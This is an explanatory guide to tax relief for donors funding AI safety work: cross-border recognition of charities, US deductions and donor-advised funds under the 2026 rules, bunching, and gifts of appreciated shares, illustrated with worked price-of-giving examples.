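# Tax vehicles and cross-border giving for AI safety donors

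## What makes a gift tax-deductible and what the relief is worth

Many governments subsidize charitable gifts through tax relief, which either lowers the donor's tax bill or adds money to the gift. After relief, a $1,000 gift may cost a fairly well-paid donor in the United States $760, and a €1,000 gift may cost a French taxpayer only €340. Governments set conditions on who can receive the money and how it must reach them, and a donor who misses one of these conditions usually gets no relief.

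AI safety work is research, policy work and public campaigning that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Donors fund established charities, small projects that operate inside other charities, nonprofits registered abroad and individual researchers.

An established charity in the donor's own country easily meets the three tests below. Each of the other recipients has difficulty with at least one of them, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its work.

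### The three tests

Almost everywhere, a gift earns relief only if the donor's own tax authority recognises the recipient, the recipient is an organisation and not a person, and any charity that passes the money on keeps discretion and control over its use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, surveyed about 40 tax systems in 2020, and its report *The tax treatment of giving* describes the first two conditions as general rules with very few exceptions. The evidence here for the third condition is narrower. It comes from American, Canadian and French rules, which all require discretion and control but differ on how much control is enough.

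Each country decides for itself what counts as a charity, so a gift to the same organisation can be deductible in one country but not another. For example, PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its global body has Dutch public-benefit (ANBI) status, so Dutch donors can deduct their gifts to it. American donors cannot. To get a deduction, they have to give to PauseAI US, a separate organisation with American charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. PauseAI refers British donors to the Charities Aid Foundation and German donors to Stiftungen.org, domestic charities that can accept the gift and make a grant abroad.

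Organisations that raise money in several countries often obtain charitable status in more than one. Giving What We Can's *Tax-deductibility of donations* lists a registered charity in England and Wales, which also has ANBI status in the Netherlands, and a 501(c)(3) organisation in the United States. The English charity could get Dutch status because the Netherlands is unusually open to foreign charities. According to the OECD's *The tax treatment of cross-border philanthropy*, the Dutch authorities register foreign bodies from anywhere on the same terms as domestic ones. Most countries outside the European Economic Area gave little or no relief for gifts to foreign charities when the OECD asked. Within the Area, court rulings require tax authorities to consider claims for gifts to comparable charities in other member states, but the donor has to prove that the charity is comparable.

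Until 1938, US law let individuals deduct gifts to charities created anywhere. Congress then limited the deduction to gifts to domestic charities. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), interprets this limit as applying to where the charity was created, not where it spends individuals' gifts. An American charity may therefore spend deductible gifts from individuals on research in Berlin or Melbourne.

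**The gift must go to an organisation.** A donor who pays an independent researcher's rent for six months has made a private gift. In the United States, gifts to individuals are not deductible, as the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions* states. Sending the money through a charity does not help if the donor names the person who is to benefit. Under the IRS's *Publication 526, Charitable Contributions* (2025), a gift to a disaster relief fund is deductible, but a gift to the same fund for one particular family is not. By the same reasoning, a donor can deduct a gift to a charity that runs a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, but not if the donor marks the gift for one fellow.

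According to the OECD, tax relief is generally limited to gifts to organisations because tax officials cannot check whether every private gift serves the public. Governments make the organisations responsible for this instead. Exceptions are rare and came out of emergencies. Chile gives tax relief for direct gifts to individuals during a declared national emergency, and the US Congress passed a special act for the families of victims of the 2019 mass shooting in Virginia Beach.

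**Discretion and control.** Without a rule on control the other two would be easy to avoid. A donor could give to a domestic charity on the understanding that it would forward the money to a foreign group, or to a friend. The IRS closed that route in *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963), a published ruling that works through five arrangements:

- A foreign organisation sets up an American charity to raise funds and send home whatever remains after expenses. Gifts are not deductible.
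- American supporters of a foreign organisation set up a charity whose charter commits it to forwarding what it collects. Gifts are not deductible.
- An existing American charity agrees to run a campaign for a foreign organisation and tells donors that the money will go there. Gifts made for that purpose are not deductible.
- An American charity makes grants to foreign groups out of its general funds, for purposes it has reviewed and approved. Gifts are deductible.
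- An American charity works abroad through a foreign subsidiary and controls every part of the subsidiary's operations. Gifts are deductible.

In the arrangements that failed, the IRS held that the American charity was "only nominally the donee" and that the foreign body was the real one.

A charity may want to raise money for particular projects run by foreign charities without becoming a conduit. The IRS (2009), in a letter to a member of Congress, explained that a 1966 ruling allows this if the charity's board approves each grant and can withdraw approval at any time, donors do not earmark their gifts for a particular foreign charity, and the charity has full control of the money. The deduction depends, roughly, on whether someone other than the donor can refuse the grant. Donors can still express a preference without losing the deduction, as long as it is non-binding. PauseAI, for example,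 tells Americans who prefer its global body that they can note this as a non-binding preference in their gift to PauseAI US.

A charity can also fund groups that have no charitable status anywhere, as long as it retains control and discretion over the money. The IRS allowed this in *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), provided the charity also limits the money to specific projects that further its own purposes and keeps records of how the group spent it. Fiscal sponsors, which are charities that receive and control money for projects with no charitable status of their own, can operate largely because of this ruling.

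Other countries differ in how much control a charity must keep over the money it passes on. According to Le Mouvement associatif (2017), a French federation of associations, France requires an organisation to do more than collect funds for foreign bodies; it must define the programme itself, keep command of it and be able to document what local partners did with the money. Canada loosened its rules in 2022. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Registered charities making grants to non-qualified donees* (2023) explains that a charity can fund a group without charitable status either by treating the work as its own and directing it continuously or, since the 2022 change, by making a grant for the group's own work and accounting for how the group uses the money. Even so, the law firm Torkin Manes notes that a Canadian charity still cannot act as a conduit or accept a gift that the donor directs to such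 a group.

The IRS allows no deduction for gifts to political campaigns or to organisations whose purpose is lobbying, although some other countries, including France, give tax relief for certain political gifts.

### Deductions, credits and top-ups

A qualifying gift earns tax relief in one of three main forms, and headline rates cannot be compared without knowing which form each one refers to.

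A deduction lowers the donor's taxable income. Its value depends on the donor's marginal rate, which is the tax rate on their last dollar of income. In the United States in 2026, a $1,000 deduction saves $240 for a donor in the 24% bracket and $120 for one in the 12% bracket. The same gift therefore costs a richer donor less after tax. Deductions are the most common form of tax relief for giving. The OECD counted 22 countries that used them in 2020, including the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia.

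A tax credit comes off the tax bill itself, so its value does not depend on the donor's bracket. In France, gifts made in 2026 to most bodies of general interest earn a 66% reduction, according to Service-Public's *Income tax* page, so a gift of €200 takes €132 off the bill. To benefit in full, a donor needs a tax bill at least as large as the credit, unless the state refunds the difference, as New Zealand does. The OECD found credits in twelve countries, including Canada.

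Under Gift Aid, the British top-up scheme, the charity claims 25p from the government for every £1 that a taxpayer gives. Donors who pay tax above the basic rate of 20% can also claim relief for themselves.

The 25% top-up is less generous than a 24% deduction because it is calculated on what the donor paid, not on the total the charity receives. In general, a top-up at rate m equals relief at a rate of m/(1 + m) on that total, so a 25% top-up equals 20% relief (0.25/1.25).

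The form of the relief also affects how much a charity receives by default. When a UK basic-rate taxpayer gives £100 and signs the Gift Aid declaration, the charity receives £125. An American's $100 gift is worth only $100 to the charity, because the tax saving goes to the donor later. To pass that saving on, a donor in the 24% bracket has to give about $132 up front, for a final cost of $100.

### The price of giving

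One number puts all these forms on the same scale. The price of giving is what it costs the donor, after relief and fees, for the recipient to get one unit of money:

price of giving = (1 − t) / (1 − f)

Here t is the rate of relief, the share of the whole gift (including any top-up) that the state pays, and f is any intermediary's fee, as a share of the money that passes through it. On a gift of G, the state pays tG and the donor pays (1 − t)G. The intermediary keeps fG, so the recipient gets (1 − f)G. Dividing the donor's cost by the amount the recipient gets gives (1 − t)/(1 − f).

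With no relief and no fee the price is 1. For a gift of 1,000 made directly to a recognised charity:

- A US donor in the 24% bracket who gets full marginal relief pays $760. For 2026, the IRS (2025) applies that rate to a single person's taxable income above $105,700, up to $201,775. "Full marginal relief" is a real assumption, since the 2026 rules give many donors less.
- A UK higher-rate taxpayer, who pays 40% on the top slice of income, pays £600. The donor hands over £800, the charity claims £200, and the donor claims back another £200.
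- A French taxpayer with 66% relief pays €340.

Official British examples start from what the donor hands over, so the price has to be calculated from them. The government page *Tax relief when you donate to a charity* gives an example in which a £100 gift becomes £125 and a 40% taxpayer claims back £25, which is 20% of £125. The gift therefore costs the donor £75. Dividing that by £125 gives 0.60, the same price as above, so t is 0.40. The *Gift Aid* page from LITRG, a British tax charity, has the same calculation alongside its figures for 2026/27. A higher-rate taxpayer who never claims the £25 pays £100 for £125, a price of 0.80, the same as a basic-rate taxpayer.

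Suppose the money has to go through an intermediary that charges an illustrative 5% of the whole amount, including the top-up.

| Donor | t | Price, no fee | Price, 5% fee | Cost of getting 1,000 to the recipient, 5% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 24% bracket (2026) | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.80 | $800 |
| United Kingdom, higher rate (2026/27) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | £632 |
| France, 66% reduction (2026) | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 | €358 |

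The fee raises every price by about 5.3%, which is small next to the relief. Giving through an intermediary that makes the gift eligible for relief costs less than giving directly without relief whenever the fee rate f is lower than the relief rate t. For the American donor, the fee would have to exceed 24% before a direct gift to a foreign nonprofit became cheaper.

Some costs do not shrink with the gift, which makes this less safe than it sounds. A flat charge of $50 takes 5% of a $1,000 gift but 25% of a $200 gift. At 25%, the American donor would do slightly better to send the money directly and forgo the deduction.

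The price also shows how strongly tax relief favours recognised recipients. For the same personal cost, a French donor can get almost three times as much money to a charity at 0.34 as to an independent researcher at 1, so the researcher's work would have to be about 2.9 times as valuable per euro to be the better choice. The equivalent figure is about 1.7 for the British donor and 1.3 for the American. Differences in how well recipients use money could plausibly exceed these ratios, and Giving What We Can advises donors to use tax benefits where possible while keeping their attention on impact.

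### The order of decisions

The recipient's legal identity is the first thing to check, because it alone can determine whether a gift is deductible. "An AI safety group" might be a charity, a project inside one, a foreign foundation, a company or an informal group, and its name often doesn't show which. American donors can look up an organisation in the IRS's online search tool. In nearly every country, a direct gift to an individual gets no tax relief, so the useful question is whether a charity would choose to fund that person.

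The next factor is the country where the donor pays tax, which may not be where they hold citizenship or a bank account. That country's rules determine which charities are recognised and what form the relief takes, and so whether the donor can give directly or needs an intermediary.

The third decision is which asset to give. Cash qualifies wherever relief exists, and in 2020 the OECD found that Austria, Finland, Israel, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden limited their incentives to cash. The United States generally lets donors deduct the market value of property. For a donor whose shares have risen a great deal, giving the shares instead of cash can change the after-tax cost of the gift more than the choice of intermediary does.

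Finally, the relief depends on the size of the gift, with thresholds that vary according to the factors above. In France, the reduction covers gifts of up to 20% of taxable income, and the donor can carry the excess forward for five years. Under the Dutch rules that the OECD recorded in 2020, ordinary gifts were deductible only if they came to at least 1% of the donor's income and at least €60. A Dutch donor with an income of €50,000 who gave €400 to a fully recognised charity would have passed all three tests but received no deduction, because the minimum at that income was €500.

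## Cash gifts and donor-advised funds in the United States

Since the start of 2026, American donors who itemise have faced a minimum much like the Dutch one. Congress introduced it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law of July 2025, along with a small deduction for people who do not itemise and a cap on what deductions are worth to the highest earners. Under these rules, a single donor with AGI of $200,000 who gives $10,000 a year may save between $240 and $2,160 in tax, depending almost entirely on the rest of their tax return.

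### The deduction in 2026

American taxpayers either take a fixed standard deduction or itemise their deductible expenses. For 2026 the IRS set the standard deduction at $16,100 for a single person, $24,150 for a head of household and $32,200 for a married couple filing jointly. Itemised deductions include charitable gifts, mortgage interest, state and local taxes and a few other expenses. A gift therefore earns full marginal relief only if the donor's other itemised deductions already exceed the standard deduction, and most people's don't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026), 9% of all taxpayers itemised in 2023, as did 21% of those with adjusted gross income between $100,000 and $500,000.

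From 2026, people who take the standard deduction can also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 on a joint return. Section 170 of the U.S. tax code, *Charitable, etc., contributions and gifts*, limits this deduction to cash gifts to public charities and a few similar bodies, and excludes gifts to DAFs. A non-itemiser in the 24% bracket who gives $1,000 directly to an AI safety charity therefore saves $240, but would save nothing by putting the money into a DAF. Donors cannot carry an unused part of the allowance into the next year, according to the law firm Taft's bulletin *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA*.

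Lawyers disagree about whether this deduction lowers AGI. Taft says it does, while Larry's Tax Law, a blog from the law firm Foster Garvey, calls it a below-the-line deduction, which is subtracted after AGI is calculated. The deduction's place in section 170 probably favours the blog's reading. The federal income tax saving is the same either way, but the answer could affect other limits that depend on AGI.

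**The 0.5% floor.** Donors who itemise can deduct only the part of their year's giving that exceeds 0.5% of AGI (in the statute, 0.5% of their "contribution base", which for most people equals AGI). At an AGI of $200,000 the floor is $1,000, so a gift of $10,000 produces a deduction of $9,000. For someone in the 24% bracket who would itemise anyway, that deduction saves $2,160, and the floor raises the price of giving from 0.76 to 0.78. The floor removes a larger share of the deduction for small gifts. An itemiser with this income who gives $1,000 gets no relief, while a non-itemiser with the same income deducts the whole amount.

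**The 35% cap.** In the top bracket of 37%, which in 2026 begins at $640,600 of taxable income for a single person and $768,700 for a couple, each dollar of itemised deductions now saves 35 cents. Congress wrote this as a fraction. Under section 68, the U.S. Code's *Overall limitation on itemized deductions*, a taxpayer reduces itemised deductions by 2/37 of the smaller of two amounts:

- the itemised deductions themselves;
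- the amount by which taxable income, with those deductions added back, exceeds the start of the 37% bracket.

For someone well inside the bracket, the deductions are the smaller amount, so they shrink to 35/37 of their size. At a 37% tax rate, they then save exactly 35% of their original value. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a couple with $1 million of taxable income and $100,000 of itemised deductions, who lose $5,405 of the deductions and pay $2,000 more tax. Someone whose income, with deductions added back, is only $20,000 above the threshold loses at most 2/37 of $20,000, or $1,081 of deductions.

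The floor applies before the fraction. If a single donor with AGI of $1 million, who itemises anyway, gives $100,000 in cash, the floor removes $5,000, the fraction removes 2/37 of the remaining $95,000, and the donor deducts $89,865. At 37% that saves $33,250, so the price of giving is about 0.67. In a similar example in *Year-End Charitable Planning*, the lawyers Santoro and Hellmuth (2025) take the fraction from the full $100,000 and reach a deduction of $89,595. That looks like a mistake, because section 68 applies to deductions "otherwise allowable", which excludes what the floor has already removed.

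**The 60% ceiling.** A donor can deduct cash gifts to public charities, including DAF sponsors, only up to 60% of AGI in one year, and can carry the excess forward for up to five years. Few donors who give out of salary will reach this limit, but someone who gives away most of a windfall might. Santoro and Hellmuth give the example of a donor with AGI of $500,000 who gives $400,000 in 2026. The ceiling limits the deduction to $300,000, and the floor reduces it by another $2,500, to $297,500. The donor carries forward the remaining $100,000 and the $2,500. In 2027, with the same income and no new gifts, the donor deducts $100,000 after that year's floor.

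A donor can recover deductions lost to the floor only if their giving exceeds the ceiling. Santoro and Hellmuth think the floor probably applies to deductions carried forward from 2025 when the donor uses them in 2026 or later, but they do not consider this settled.

Donors aged 70½ or older can avoid most of this by having the trustee of their individual retirement account (IRA) pay a charity directly. The payment does not count as taxable income, so they benefit whether or not they itemise. The yearly limit was $108,000 in 2025 and rises with inflation. These payments cannot go to a donor-advised fund.

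For a cash gift of any size, the donor needs a bank record or a written communication from the charity. For a gift of $250 or more, the donor also needs a written acknowledgment from the charity before claiming the deduction, according to the IRS's *Tips for tracking charitable donations* (2026).

### Bunching

The standard deduction is available every year, whether or not the taxpayer gives anything. A donor can therefore make several years' worth of gifts in one year, itemise that year, and take the standard deduction in the others.

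For example, a single donor might have AGI of $200,000, other itemisable deductions of $8,000 a year and giving of $10,000 a year. Itemising would give a deduction of $17,000 a year, made up of the $8,000 and the $9,000 of gifts above the floor. The standard deduction plus the $1,000 deduction for non-itemisers comes to $17,100, so the donor does slightly better not to itemise and deducts $51,300 over three years.

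If the donor puts $30,000 into a DAF in the first year and grants it to charities over three years, the first year's deductions are $8,000 plus $29,000. In the other two years the donor takes only the standard deduction, because grants from a DAF bring no further deduction.

| | $10,000 given directly each year | $30,000 into a DAF in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deductions, year 1 | $17,100 | $37,000 |
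| Deductions, year 2 | $17,100 | $16,100 |
| Deductions, year 3 | $17,100 | $16,100 |
| Total deductions | $51,300 | $69,200 |
| Tax saved by giving, at 24% | $720 | $5,016 |
| Price of giving, before fees | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Bunching adds $17,900 of deductions, which saves $4,296 in tax at a 24% rate. The calculation uses 2026 figures for all three years, and the donor's taxable income stays within the 24% bracket even in the year of the large deduction.

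A donor who gives a charity $30,000 at once gets the same deductions without a DAF and without paying a sponsor. The DAF is useful to someone who wants the deduction now but would rather choose recipients later or pay a charity in yearly instalments. The donor could also put $28,000 in the DAF and give $1,000 in cash directly to a charity in each of the other two years. The deductions would still total $69,200, with less money going through the account.

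How much bunching saves depends heavily on the donor's other deductions. If the same donor had $20,000 of them, perhaps from a mortgage and state taxes, they would itemise every year even without bunching. Bunching would then only avoid two of the three annual floors, which preserves $2,000 of deductions and saves $480 of tax. More donors are in this position than a few years ago, because Congress raised the limit on deductions for state and local tax from $10,000 to $40,000 in 2025 ($40,400 in 2026).

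Some donors give too little for bunching to help. For a donor with $8,000 of other deductions and an AGI of $200,000, bunching three years of gifts saves more tax than giving separately each year only if the gifts exceed about $4,030 a year. If that donor gives $2,000 a year, they would have only $13,000 to itemise in the bunched year, which is less than the standard deduction. They would do better to give directly each year and claim the $1,000 deduction each time.

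Financial advisers have adopted the technique since the floor came in. Greenberg (2026), in *Charitable giving shifts to targeted gifts as new tax rules bite*, quotes an adviser whose clients put two or three years of giving into a DAF at a time. The standard deduction is a small part of the calculation for the wealthy families these advisers serve, but nearly all of it for a middle-income donor.

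The main drawback of bunching is that the donor must have $30,000 available in the first year and cannot get it back if they lose their job in the second.

### How a donor-advised fund works

The number of DAF accounts rose from 160,000 in 2006 to 873,228 in 2019, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress on tax. By fiscal year 2024 there were 3.56 million, according to Chariot's summary of research based on sponsors' tax filings. Chariot sells DAF payment tools to charities.

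1. The donor opens an account with a sponsor, a public charity that maintains DAFs, and gives it money. The gift is irrevocable. The donor takes the deduction for that year, provided the sponsor acknowledges in writing that it has "exclusive legal control" over the assets.
2. The sponsor now owns the money. Under the definition in section 4966, part of the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), the account carries a record of the donor's contributions, but the sponsor owns and controls it. The donor keeps only "advisory privileges" over grants and investments.
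3. The sponsor invests the balance, usually in a portfolio that the donor picks from a menu. Because the money belongs to a charity, the donor pays no tax on growth, but growth does not earn a further deduction either.
4. The donor recommends a grant, naming a charity and an amount.
5. The sponsor checks that the charity is eligible, that the grant serves a charitable purpose and that the donor gets nothing in return. It can refuse.
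6. The sponsor pays the charity in its own name. The donor gets no second deduction, so a thank-you letter from the charity at this stage is not a tax receipt.

The sponsor's right to refuse in step 5 satisfies the requirement of discretion and control, although a sponsor has little reason to refuse when the donor names an established American charity.

Donors can put shares as well as cash into a DAF, and for many the saving in capital gains tax is the bigger attraction.

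Sponsors generally charge a yearly percentage of the balance, often with a dollar minimum, and the investment funds inside the account deduct their own costs. Federal law does not cap sponsors' fees. Suppose, for illustration, that a sponsor charges 0.6% a year with a $100 minimum. The bunching donor above grants $10,000 at once and $10,000 after each of the next two years. The donor pays $120 on the $20,000 left for the first year and the $100 minimum on the $10,000 left for the second, or $220 in all. Ignoring investment returns, that raises the price of giving from 0.83 to about 0.84 and uses up about 5% of the $4,296 saved by bunching.

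At the same sponsor, a $1,000 balance held for a year would lose $100, or 10%.

Sponsors also set minimums for opening an account and for each grant. Small grants are common with at least some sponsors. The median grant in 2025 was $500 at DAFgiving360, a large sponsor, according to Pulse 2.0's *DAFgiving360 Donors Grant Nearly $10 Billion to Charities*. Daffy, a newer sponsor, reports a median of $100. A donor comparing sponsors should work out the yearly charge in dollars for the balance they expect to hold.

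### What a DAF may not pay for

Congress set special limits on donor-advised funds (DAFs) in 2006. Several recipients that AI safety donors might want to support fall outside those limits.

Section 4966 of the U.S. Code taxes certain payments at 20%. The sponsor owes this tax, not the donor, and any manager who knowingly approves the payment owes another 5%, up to $10,000. A $10,000 grant to an independent researcher would cost the sponsor $2,000 and the manager $500, so sponsors have every reason to turn the recommendation down. The tax falls on:

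- any payment to a natural person, whatever it is for;
- a payment to an organisation for a purpose that is not charitable, scientific, educational or the like;
- a payment to an organisation outside the main categories of public charity, unless the sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility, a procedure of prior inquiry, written agreement and reporting.

Careful supervision by the sponsor does not exempt a DAF grant to an individual. As with the deduction, sending the money through an institution does not help if the donor names the person. The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*, a guide from a membership body for American funders, gives the example of a cheque to a university for the benefit of a specified individual. A DAF can pay for a university fellowship in AI safety only if the university selects the fellows without the donor's involvement. The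 sponsor may also make grants to individuals from its other funds, where donors have no advisory privileges.

DAF sponsors can legally make grants to non-charities, such as companies, most lobbying organisations and foreign nonprofits like PauseAI's global body, but these grants take a lot of work. For a foreign charity, the sponsor may instead obtain an equivalency determination. A sponsor can decline to do the work, and probably will for a grant of a few hundred dollars. Donors should not expect to move money from a DAF to their own private foundation. Expenditure responsibility would make such a grant possible in principle, but the Council on Foundations advises against it, partly because it suggests that the donor still controls the money.

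Under section 4967, if a donor recommends a grant that gives them, their family or certain connected people or businesses a "more than incidental benefit", the tax is 125% of the benefit. Either the person who gave the advice or the person who benefited must pay it. A manager who knowingly agrees to the grant owes 10%, again up to $10,000. A third provision, section 4958, covers payments straight from a DAF to the donor, an adviser to the account or their relatives. According to the Federal Register, the entire amount of any such grant, loan or salary counts as an excess benefit, even if the person did useful work for it.

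Sponsors and donors still have no clear rule for which benefits count as "incidental". In 2017 the Treasury and the IRS said they were considering a rule under which a DAF grant that buys the donor a ticket to a charity's event would violate section 4967, and another that would let a DAF pay a donor's existing pledge under certain conditions. They have not turned either proposal into a regulation. In a field as small as AI safety, a donor's employment is more likely to cause a problem. For example, a donor who works for a four-person research charity would be taking a serious risk by recommending a grant that covers their own salary.

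### The 2023 proposed regulations

For seventeen years, DAF sponsors had little guidance beyond the statute and an interim notice. In November 2023 the Treasury and the IRS published proposed regulations under section 4966 in the Federal Register for comment. Most of the controversy was about which accounts count as DAFs.

Under the proposal, an account would satisfy the part of the definition about donors' contributions if the sponsor keeps a formal record of who gave what. Donors would have advisory privileges if, for example, the sponsor allows non-binding recommendations or its marketing material mentions them, even if nobody ever gives advice. The Treasury and the IRS rejected commenters' request for a narrower test, which would have counted advice only if it named a recipient and an amount. They proposed exceptions for accounts that pay only one identified public charity, and for certain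 scholarship and disaster relief funds.

A personal investment adviser who manages both a donor's own money and the donor's DAF would often count as a donor-adviser. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*, the DAF could not then pay that adviser, although such arrangements are now common. Fiscal sponsors also worry about the broad definition, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* notes. If donors to a sponsored project advise on its spending, the project's fund might become a DAF, which cannot pay individuals.

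The regulations were still only a proposal in mid-2026, more than two and a half years later. EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025) reports that the Treasury kept them on its list of work for the year to June 2026 but removed other DAF items. In May 2026 the Council on Foundations (2026) asked the Treasury to finish them and to propose rules under section 4967 too, arguing that the two sections are hard to understand separately. *The State of Play* (2026), by the planned-giving software company PG Calc, describes a "deeply gridlocked path forward". An ordinary donor who recommends grants to public charities would notice little change if the proposal took effect as written.

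### The dispute over unspent money

Donors get their deduction when they pay into a DAF, but charities get nothing until the sponsor makes a grant, and federal law sets no deadline for the grant. In the bunching example, the government gives up $5,016 in the first year, while the last $10,000 reaches a charity two years later and could just as legally arrive after twenty. Private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* notes that DAFs have no such requirement.

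Critics regard this as a public subsidy for money that may not be doing any public good. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gilded Giving 2026* that the biggest donors prefer to fund intermediaries rather than charities directly, and that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar the ultra-wealthy give. *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, proposes publicly ranking sponsors by the share of their assets they pay out, so that they would compete to distribute money instead of accumulating it.

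DAF sponsors defend the funds by citing payout rates. The main source is the Donor Advised Fund Research Collaborative's *The annual DAF report 2025* (2025), which uses IRS filings for fiscal year 2024. According to Chariot's account of the report, the payout rate was 25.3% for DAFs and 8.1% for private foundations. Cohn (2026) reports in *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* that the largest foundations pay out only just over 5%. Daffy claims a rate of 55% for its members in 2025. DAFgiving360 cites a survey in which 73% of its donors said they give more because they have a DAF.

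The payout figures are good evidence that DAFs as a group are not dormant, but weaker evidence about individual accounts, since a quarter of all assets could leave each year while many donors recommend no grants. Sponsors granted $64.9 billion, which is 20% of the $326 billion they held, so the 25.3% payout rate must use a smaller base, presumably the balance at the start of the year. Some grants may go to another DAF, which section 4966 allows. Donors contributed $89.6 billion in the same year, nearly $25 billion more than sponsors granted.

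The survey result deserves less weight. It comes from a sponsor's own customers, who may not know what they would have given otherwise.

Neither side has shown how much charities lose from the delay, or whether DAFs increase total giving enough to make up for it. A single donor can deal with the problem more easily than Congress can. Someone who bunches three years of gifts can schedule the grants on the day they contribute the money. Many donors already do something similar. Recurring grants made up 38% of all grants at DAFgiving360 in 2025, according to Pulse 2.0. A donor might reasonably hold money back to see which AI safety projects turn out well, but setting a date to decide helps keep the pause from becoming permanent.

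### Getting a grant to an AI safety charity

Suppose the bunching donor wants $10,000 to reach PauseAI US. The donor finds the charity's legal name and employer identification number (EIN), the nine-digit number that identifies an American organisation for tax, and looks up the EIN in the IRS's search tool. The donor then finds the same number on the sponsor's list of charities and submits the recommendation. The sponsor runs its checks and pays the charity. It also helps to tell the charity what to expect, because the payment will arrive under the sponsor's name and may not show who recommended it.

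Donors often have trouble identifying the right organisation by name. "PauseAI" could mean the American charity or the Dutch body, and a sponsor can pay the American one far more easily. Some research and policy groups have a sister organisation for lobbying with almost the same name. Others use a brand name in public and a different legal name on their tax filings. If a donor picks the wrong entry, the sponsor may reject the grant or pay an eligible charity that the donor never meant to support. In most of these cases, the EIN is enough to identify the right organisation.

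A group missing from the sponsor's list may be a new charity, in which case the donor can send the sponsor its EIN and IRS determination letter and ask for a manual review. It may also be a project inside another charity, in which case the grant has to go to that charity with a note about its purpose. If the group has no American charitable status, the sponsor has to decide whether expenditure responsibility is worth the effort, and the money stays in the account until it does. The donor has already received the deduction and cannot withdraw the gift to send it another way, so anyone opening a DAF to support an unusual recipient should ask the sponsor about that recipient before contributing.

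Donors also run into trouble in late December, because a gift counts for tax purposes on the day the donor completes it to the sponsor. If a $30,000 bank transfer meant for 2026 arrives on 2 January 2027, the whole amount normally becomes a 2027 gift. The donor can still itemise in 2027, so this usually only delays the relief, but the delay can be expensive for someone whose income was unusually high in 2026 and who will be in a lower tax bracket in 2027.

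The date of a DAF grant doesn't affect the donor's tax, but it can matter to the charity, which may be trying to meet a matching offer or close its annual budget by 31 December. A recommendation on 29 December leaves the sponsor two days to check and pay the grant, in the busiest week of its year. A donor who is too late for a DAF grant can give cash directly to the charity and wait until January to use the DAF. If they take the standard deduction and have made no other cash gifts that year, the first $1,000 of the direct gift is deductible.

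## Giving appreciated shares in the United States

Donors can give a charity or DAF shares or funds that have risen in value instead of cash. Americans owe capital gains tax on the growth if they sell such shares, but not if they give them away, and the charity owes none when it sells them. Donors who itemise and have held the shares for more than a year can usually also deduct the full market value, including the untaxed growth. For a well-paid donor, the two advantages together can cut the cost of a gift by more than a third.

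### Which shares to give

The best shares to give are those that have grown most in proportion to their cost, as long as the donor has held them for more than a year. If the donor has held them for a year or less, the deduction is generally limited to what they paid. In an IRS example, stock bought for $800 and donated five months later, when it is worth $1,000, produces a deduction of only $800. The donor still avoids tax on the $200 gain, but for an itemiser the smaller deduction roughly offsets that saving, because short-term gains are taxed at the same rates as salary. A donor who has held shares for eleven months should probably wait until they have held them for more than a year.

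Donors should usually sell shares that have lost money and give the cash, as Kiplinger's *The Benefits of Donating Stock to a Donor-Advised Fund* advises. Suppose a donor paid $10,000 for shares now worth $6,000. Giving the shares produces a $6,000 deduction, but the donor can't claim the $4,000 loss. Selling them and giving the cash produces the same deduction and lets the donor use the loss to offset other gains.

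Donors can deduct gifts of long-held shares to public charities, including DAF sponsors, up to 30% of AGI in one year, a lower ceiling than for cash. They can carry any excess forward for up to five years. If a donor with AGI of $150,000 gives $50,000 of shares in 2026, the ceiling limits the amount counted that year to $45,000. The 0.5% floor reduces the deduction to $44,250, and the donor carries forward $5,750. Donors can choose a 50% ceiling instead if they deduct only what the shares cost them, but this rarely makes sense unless the shares have barely risen in value.

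### A $50,000 gift

DAFgiving360's *Donating publicly traded securities to charity* gives the example of a donor with AGI of $300,000 who bought 1,000 shares at $5 each five years ago. The shares are now worth $50,000, and the donor pays capital gains tax at 15%. The table adds the income tax saving and the price of giving for a donor in the 24% bracket who would itemise anyway. At this income, the 24% bracket means a married couple filing jointly, since a single person would be in a higher one.

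| | Sell, then give the cash | Give the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax on $45,000 | $6,750 | $0 |
| Amount the charity receives | $43,250 | $50,000 |
| Deduction after the $1,500 floor | $41,750 | $48,500 |
| Income tax saved at 24% | $10,020 | $11,640 |
| Net cost to the donor | $33,230 | $31,610 |
| Price of giving | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The net cost starts from $43,250 in both columns, because that is what the couple could have kept by selling the shares and giving nothing. Giving the shares directly gets $6,750 more to the charity and leaves the couple $1,620 better off.

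The example leaves out some taxes that make selling worse. Couples with income above $250,000 pay a 3.8% federal surtax on investment gains, which would add $1,710. Most states tax gains too. The sale would also raise the couple's AGI to $345,000 if the $300,000 does not already include the gain, but that would raise the floor by only $225.

A bigger problem is that DAFgiving360 assumes no other itemised deductions but calculates the tax saving on the whole deduction. A couple in that position would give up the $32,200 standard deduction to itemise, so the $50,000 gift would lower their taxable income by only $16,300 and save $3,912 of income tax, not $11,640. Their price of giving would be 0.79 if they gave the shares and 0.95 if they sold them first. Giving the shares is still clearly cheaper, but both routes cost more than the published example suggests.

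The formula for the price of giving needs one more term for shares:

price of giving = (1 − t − c) / (1 − f)

Here c is the capital gains tax avoided, as a share of the gift's value. It equals the capital gains rate times the proportion of the value that is growth. In the table, c is 15% × 90%, or 0.135, and t is 0.233 after the floor. For shares that have grown by only 10%, c is about 0.014, and the donor may reasonably decide the paperwork is not worth it.

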